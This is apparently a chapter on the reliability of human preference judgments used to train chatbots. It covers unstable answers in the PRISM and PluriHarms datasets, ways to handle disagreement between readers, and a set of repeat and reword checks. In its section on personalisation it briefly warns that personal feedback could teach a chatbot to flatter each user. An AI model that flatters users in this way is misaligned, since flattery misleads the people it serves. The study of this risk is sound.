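Choosing between two texts is more concrete than judging a policy, so non-attitudes should be rare when one text is clearly better. They are more likely when the texts are nearly the same, or when the question is about something the reader has never thought about, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

Random answers weaken a result but do not reverse it. Suppose 30% of answers are coin tosses and the other 70% favour text A seven times out of ten. A's win rate is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%, so A still wins. Readers without a preference are a greater danger when they follow a habit, such as choosing the longer text or the one on the left.

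### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists found that even people who care about a choice may not have a settled preference. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people often chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This may also explain the disagreements between ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers. Wording can change which considerations seem relevant. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing.

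A constructed preference can still be informative. A reader who chooses A in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, but when asked twice would give the same answer only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). One contradiction therefore does not show that a reader has no preference. However, a generator should not learn from choices that depend on the wording of the question or the position of the options.

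Readers can also have stable preferences but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same answer as before a week later, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding, but interviewing a few readers about how they reached their answers might. With more data, researchers can use differential item functioning analysis, which compares people from different groups who answer related questions similarly. If they still answer one question differently, they may be interpreting it differently. The developer should then ask about each meaning of "helpful" separately, since training a different model for each group would treat a fault in the question as a difference in values.

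### Repeated and similar items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the models' answers. They used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 crowd workers rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

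Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to search each dataset for pairs of similar prompts for which the same reader had given scores. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

These percentages do not measure how often readers contradicted themselves, because the paired items were similar but not always identical. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical chatbot answers, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, readers gave different scores to different answers, which is not a contradiction. A robustness check on a wider pool of 43,933 pairs found 54.9% inconsistent, but that pool probably also contains many pairs of different answers, because PRISM shows up to four answers to the same opening prompt.

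The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers considered equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was meant to be more harmful. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, readers gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers expected.

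The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of whether readers' preferences are stable. Readers' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and in 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one reader scored 100 and 0.

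The average score for the reactor requests also changed with the wording, from 79.6 to 64.7. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by at most 1.1 points because individual changes cancelled out. The average can therefore be stable even when individual answers aren't, but researchers need to check this for each question. Three pairs are too few to show how often wording changes the average.

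### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. One reader gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello": "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in doing the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

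The 57% is a share of cases that were already inconsistent, so it does not mean that 57% of readers or answers lacked a preference. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. They assigned the categories by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes.

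Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, because after the opening turn PRISM shows two answers from the same model together, and these can be identical. Partway through a conversation about slavery, one reader gave scores of 90 and 59 to the same long reply about changing the subject. The reader is unlikely to have received it word for word in two separate conversations. Several of the published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which might come from a slider left in the middle. These cases still show unreliable scores, but they may be weak evidence of whether opinions last.

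### What filtering readers changed

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent readers changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This sounds as though unstable answers had decided nearly one verdict in five, but the measure of consistency was indirect. For each reader, the researchers compared how much scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random groups of prompts:

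$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the reader's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the same size}}$$

No prompt was repeated, so a reader who considers some privacy questions harmless and others dangerous gets a high inconsistency value, even though both opinions may be stable. Readers who were more consistent by this measure gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent readers therefore also removed many of the more lenient ones, so some verdicts were bound to change.

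It is also unclear how the headline figure was calculated. The appendix describes a simulation that drew five readers at a time and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all readers, drawing only from the more consistent readers changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them.

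A reader who always misses the same factual error would pass every consistency check, so even a better filter would not identify which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting readers would improve a reward model.

### Inattention, noise models and cost

The simplest objection is that these readers were not paying attention and that better screening would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among readers who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording. This only partly answers the objection, because people who pass a check can still lose concentration later. Inattention explains the greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 about as well as a missing preference does, but those scores are uninformative for training either way. The distinction matters more for the reactor prompts, because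 screening would not stop attentive readers from responding to the wording.

Statistical models can allow for unstable answers. A Bradley–Terry model, for example, can include a separate reliability parameter for each reader or prompt. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different problems need different remedies, because a non-attitude should be discarded while a constructed preference may call for a better question. They also point out that inconsistency went with lower harm scores, so it was not just random noise, although this relies on their indirect measure. A more basic problem is that if each reader judges each item only once, a model can't distinguish an unstable reader from one with unusual but firm tastes. Repeating items would provide the data needed to distinguish them, so repetition and modelling work together.

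A basic test of stability adds little to a study's cost. In the researchers' example, five people each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. Full retesting after a week or two, with interviews and comparisons between groups, could add 50% or more to the cost, so they recommend it for research and for datasets that many developers will use.

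### Disagreement between readers

Readers with stable preferences can still want different things from one another, which challenges the third assumption. PRISM was designed to study such differences. Its readers were born in 75 countries, although all spoke English and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Each was asked to have six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt in at most about 50 words each.

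Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on who rated them and what they talked about. One model fell seven places from its overall rank among readers from Asia, and another rose seven among readers from Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 readers also produced very different rankings. The models are now out of date, but the study shows that a small sample can be an unreliable guide to a diverse population.

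Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a sample of readers choose one model for everybody. In the US data, even the most popular model would be a reader's first choice at most 45% of the time when shown with three randomly picked others (chance is 25%). Using the ratings of 100 white readers to choose the model worked well for the population on average but left non-white readers worse off.

A newer dataset covers more languages. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers, all in a local language: two that reflected opposing values, a balanced one, and a default answer from a Llama model. Within every country, people's choices varied widely between secular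 and traditional values, and between self-expression and security.

Part of that spread is probably noise. If the prompts were evenly divided, each person's position on each scale came from only about seven choices, which the researchers scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. If everyone chose at random among the three, people's average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some people would appear traditional and others secular by chance. Repeating some prompts would show how much of the variation is stable.

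The survey also found that a study can hide real disagreement by leaving out answers that some readers would prefer. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers reflecting diverse values raised this to 60%.

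The researchers therefore used that kind of prompt to build a second dataset, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study disagreement about the same texts. Readers explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and these explanations can help show whether they interpreted the task differently.

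### How an average can hide a majority

Suppose 70% of readers choose text A over text B with probability 0.6, and the other 30% choose A with probability 0.1. In pooled comparisons, A's win rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

so A loses, although most readers lean towards it. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to prefer B. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the majority's preference is weak and the minority's is strong. Counting each reader's usual choice as one vote would select A, while pooling the choices gives more weight to the stronger preference. The developer has to decide which rule suits the product.

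If each reader makes only one comparison, the data look the same as they would if everyone chose A 45% of the time. Asking the same readers again would help. If everyone had a 45% chance of choosing A, two independent answers from the same person would match 50.5% of the time. With the two groups, they would match 61% of the time:

$$0.7\,(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) + 0.3\,(0.1^2 + 0.9^2) = 0.61$$

Repeated items can therefore reveal stable differences as well as unstable answers.

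In this example, the developer could match more choices by giving different readers different texts. Giving everyone B matches 55% of choices, while giving A to the majority group and B to the minority matches 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 69%. But the developer has to know which group each reader belongs to. If the program identifies members of each group correctly with probability $a$, it matches $0.31 + 0.38a$ of choices, which beats giving everyone B only if $a$ is above about 63%.

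### Four ways to use conflicting answers

A developer can reduce the answers to a majority label, model their distribution, train a model for each group, or adapt to each reader.

| Approach | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One or a few readers per text | A 51% majority looks the same as a unanimous one |
| Distribution of answers | Several readers per text | The generator may still have to give everyone one answer |
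| Group-specific models | A full sample from every group, and personal data | Readers differ from the average of their group |
| Personalisation | Many answers from each reader | The model learns noise, or learns to flatter |

Majority labels are the cheapest to collect, but they are unreliable with few readers. If 60% of people would accept a text, most of a three-person panel will reject it 35% of the time.

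In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared majority labels with methods that preserve disagreement between labellers. They used about 17,000 replies to people seeking emotional support, each labelled by two to four experts, and trained predictors of whether a reply was acceptable. One learned the majority label, another learned the share of experts who accepted the reply, and a third used a Bayesian method to estimate how many people in general would accept it. They then used each predictor to train a chatbot.

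Readers rated 100 replies from each chatbot on a five-point scale. Overall quality averaged 2.60 with majority labels, 2.57 with the experts' shares, 2.64 with the Bayesian method and 2.60 for the untrained chatbot. These differences are too small to justify a more complex method by themselves, and the models are old and small. Two to four experts are also too few to show much about how opinions are distributed.

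Other methods let a reward model represent disagreement in more detail. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed predicting a range of possible scores for each text instead of one number. A wide range would indicate that readers may disagree about the text, and the developer could then choose a safer text or ask more people about it.

Group-specific models make sense if members of a group want similar things, but the evidence that they do is weak. In PluriHarms, readers' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact. These figures are low partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to very dangerous and accounted for most of the variation. The survey by Zhang and colleagues likewise found wide variation within each country. Each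 group also needs its own sample, so detecting a 55% win rate takes 780 independent comparisons for one group and 3,900 for five.

Personalisation avoids treating a reader as the average of a group. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted individual readers' harm scores significantly better when adapted to those readers, although considerable errors remained. Better predictions do not show that personalised text would benefit readers, and personal feedback could teach a chatbot to flatter each user in a different way.

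The number of comparisons each reader makes also limits how precisely a study can estimate individual preferences. The median reader made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. With 19 independent comparisons, a reader's estimated preference for one kind of answer has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a 60% preference is hard to distinguish from none. With 67, the standard error is about 6 points. A practical compromise is to start with a model trained on all readers' answers and adapt it to each reader only as that reader's own answers accumulate.

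### A minimum set of checks

Four checks cover the most common problems:

| Check | How to add it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Show some pairs again, at least 20 items later or on another day | Agreement close to chance |
| Reworded items | Give half the readers a question with the same meaning but different words | A win rate that changes with the wording |
| Reversed order | Swap the two texts in half of the repeated pairs | Choices that follow the position, not the text |
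| "No preference" option | Offer it beside the two texts, with a separate "cannot judge" | Frequent use for particular texts or questions |

Repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse helps distinguish readers who favor one position from readers who choose at random. A reader who always picks the text on the left will pick the same text again when the order stays the same and the other text when it is reversed. A reader choosing at random will pick the same text again about half the time in both cases.

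Offering both "cannot judge" and "no preference" separates readers who lack the knowledge to answer from those who see no difference. Some people will choose either option to save effort, so developers should check whether readers who choose them also finish unusually quickly.

The newspaper comparing two summarisers could add these checks with 120 judgments on top of the planned 1,200. Its 120 subscribers judge only ten pairs each, too few to put 20 items between a pair and its repeat, so the newspaper could invite them back the next day to judge one pair again. If 65% of the repeated answers match, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%, which is enough to rule out purely random choices.

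To test the wording, the newspaper could show half the subscribers a different version of the main question, such as "Which of these would you pick if you could read only one?" This needs no extra judgments, but it would reliably detect only a shift of about 11 points or more, because with the design effect of 1.9 from the earlier calculation, the difference between the win rates under the two wordings has a standard error of about 4 points.

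These checks include too few repeated items to judge individual subscribers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate one reader's consistency. If repeats make up 5% to 8% of the work, each reader would need to complete at least 190 items. The newspaper should therefore use the repeats to assess the study as a whole and not exclude anyone for a single contradiction.
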